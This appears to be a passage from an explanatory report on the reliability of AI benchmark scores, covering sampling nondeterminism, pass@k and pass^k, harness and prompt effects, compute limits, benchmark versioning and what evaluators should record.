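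Horace He gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

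He then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version of it took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

Different wording does not always change the score, since both birthplaces are correct. But scores did vary in Bjarnason and colleagues' 2026 experiment. At temperature 0, the open model Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% over ten runs with one of the harnesses, a slightly wider range than at its recommended temperature of 0.6. Rounding may not explain all of this variation, because an agent's tools and their timing can also vary. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

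Lowering the temperature can also change the ability being measured. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, scored 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the simpler harness. Miller advises against using temperature 0 just to reduce noise. On a true-or-false question, a model with a 60% chance of answering correctly will always be right at temperature 0, and one with a 40% chance will always be wrong. This exaggerates the differences between questions, and repeating the test can't average those differences out.

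Deterministic software helps testers reproduce a failure exactly and find its cause. It doesn't make a score more accurate, because the set of answers it keeps reproducing may be a lucky one. Testers also can't install it on a commercial provider's servers.

### Average success, any success and consistent success

With several attempts at each task, a tester can report the average success rate, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts (pass@k), or the share it solves every time (pass^k). If a model makes *m* attempts at a task and *c* succeed, the task's contribution to each is

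$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The brackets count the ways of choosing *k* attempts, so pass@k is the chance that *k* randomly chosen attempts include at least one success, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

With the more elaborate harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard, with a 34.4% chance of success each time, the model would have solved 88% of them at least once and only 0.5% every time. The real results are much closer together because the model solves some tasks reliably and almost never solves others.

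Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several fixes and keep one that works. It also suits a test of dangerous skills, since an attacker can try repeatedly. Pass^k measures reliability, as the stricter scoring rule in Humanity's First Exam does. Average success is the natural choice for comparing models that each get one attempt. Comparing one model's pass@5 with another's average would be misleading, so a report has to state which measure it uses and the value of *k*.

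Publishing only the best run is worse than any of these. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, describes a task on which Claude Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen's results varied so much that its best score was a poor predictor of its next one.

### Prompts and harnesses

Two laboratories can run the same questions many times and still get different scores because they run them differently. In an early case, GPT-3 scored six points lower on MMLU without worked examples. Answer extraction can have a similar effect. If a chemistry question's correct answer is 0.72 g and a model replies "0.72 g, from 0.0050 mol of silver chloride", a harness that takes the last number as the answer will mark the reply wrong. If this happens to 3% of a model's correct answers, a score of 70% falls to about 68%, while a model that always ends with its final answer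 keeps its full score. Bean and colleagues recommend checking extraction programs for such bias and, where a test requires a strict format, allowing retries so that formatting mistakes don't count as a lack of ability.

Giving every model the same prompt is not always fairer, because instructions that suit one model may hide another's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to grade every model by the same rules, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find the best each model can do.

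In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) measured how much the choice of harness matters on the benchmark's 731 public tasks, including the broken ones. CAIS ran every model in Terminus-2, a simple harness that gives a model only a command line, so that all models were compared in the same way. It also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, the company's own coding agent.

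| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not tested | 51.6% |

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 in the developers' own reports. The harness also affects some models much more than others. Moving from Terminus-2 to Codex adds 4.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 14.7 for the nano version, and CAIS found a gap of about 25 points for the older GPT-5.

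A uniform harness gives every model the same conditions, but it may still favor models that are better at working with a bare command line. The Terminus-2 column is the right one for a company that plans to put different models into its own simple agent. A customer choosing between finished products would learn more from tests of each model in its developer's agent.

CAIS's scores in Codex are also 3.0, 3.7 and 0.3 points below those OpenAI reported. Chance could explain part of this, and so could differences in safeguards against copying. CAIS hid each project's history and blocked GitHub's addresses to stop agents from copying existing fixes. It warns that the benchmark's official files for the same testing software may not include these changes. Two testers could therefore run SWE-Bench Pro with the same model and harness but give agents different access to existing fixes.

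### Memory, time and token limits

A coding agent also needs a computer on which to install programs and run tests, and the computing resources available can change the agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model, one harness and six levels of computing resources. The levels ranged from the strictest, where the system stopped a task the moment it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, to one with no limit.

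| Resources | Tasks that failed because of the infrastructure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly as recommended | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | no significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline |

Giving the model up to three times the recommended resources reduced crashes but didn't significantly increase the number of tasks it solved, because it would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. With more than that, the model could use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of standard Python tools. Under tight limits, the computer runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution, but a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from economical programming to using whatever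 is available.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less computing. Anthropic tested 227 problems ten times each, and five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It recommends that benchmark makers specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system stops the task, and that they set the two so that scores at either end differ by no more than chance would explain. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on coding-agent leaderboards until testers document such settings. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a 3-point lead on a test with 66 tasks could easily be due to chance even on identical computers.

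When a test has a time limit, a model can fail because the server is slow. Anthropic noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because its models respond more slowly when many people are using them, but it did not measure the effect. Running a test on several days helps average out such differences.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to choose resources for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. The strongest models now rarely run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or reached its maximum output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows outputs of up to 128,000 tokens, so a tester who turned it on might report a higher score for the same model.

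Testers also need to use the same version of the benchmark. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the corrected tasks as version 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958).

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether testers need to rerun models or regrade old answers. If the first number changes, for example because the tasks or computing resources have changed, testers must run the models again. If the second changes, they can keep the old answers but must regrade them. If only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

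### Models that change without notice

A commercial model can change while its name stays the same. The provider may compress it to save money, reduce the amount of text it can read or introduce a bug in the software that runs it. In its guidance, the International Network warns that average scores may not reveal such problems. It advises testers to try a few questions first, compare the results with published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. A few questions will catch only serious faults, such as a badly formatted prompt that ruins most answers.

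A tester can look for smaller changes by repeating the whole test later and comparing the results question by question. Suppose a model's results change on 40 of the 400 chemistry questions between March and June, with 28 new failures and 12 new successes. If neither the model nor the tester's setup had changed, new failures and new successes should be about equally common, and a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Probably either the model has got worse or the setup has changed. To find out which, the tester can also rerun an open model from a saved copy on their own computers. If its score stays the same, the harness and grader probably didn't cause the change.

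### What to record

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations that covers the whole process from setting objectives to reporting results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends that evaluators document what they want to measure, state the uncertainty of each score and avoid claims beyond the benchmark's scope. It treats internet access as an especially important choice.

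The International Network's guidance builds on NIST's draft and gives more detail on what to keep. Besides the settings, testers should save every prompt and answer, the agent's actions and the records of any model that graded the answers. They should label trial runs and final runs, and note which settings they tried and rejected. ISED would also have them record any relationship between the tester and the developer.

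For model A's chemistry score, an invented but complete record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Accuracy on written, final-year chemistry questions, with a calculator |
| Test | Version 2.1.0, all 400 questions, no shared passages or templates |
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of the run |
| Model settings | Temperature 1, high reasoning effort, at most 32,000 output tokens |
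| Prompt | Full text, with no worked examples |
| Tools | Calculator only, no internet access |
| Harness and grader | Exact version of the code, and the rules for extracting and marking answers |
| Computer and limits | 2 processors, 4 GB of memory, 10 minutes per question |
| Attempts | One per question, with no choice of the best run |
| Failures | 3 unreadable answers marked wrong, 2 server errors rerun |
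| Preparation | 12 prompts tried on 60 other questions |
| Score | 70.0%, standard error 2.3 points |
| Comparison with model B | A alone right on 30, B alone on 18, gap 3.0 points, paired error 1.7 |
| Interests | No payment from either developer |

The entry on preparation matters because choosing the best of 12 prompts on the test itself would inflate the score. The International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for such tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. For the chemistry test, that would leave 80 to 120 questions, and with 100 questions the standard error would double to 4.6 points. Writing 60 extra questions for tuning is better if the tester has the resources.

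Even with a record this detailed, someone else can repeat the test only if they can get the questions and the same version of the model. For a public test, the most useful addition is a file showing which questions each model got right, because anyone can then make paired comparisons with models tested later. The owner of a hidden test should not publish that file, since developers could use it to work out the answer key, but can publish the two counts, 30 and 18, which are enough to calculate the paired error.
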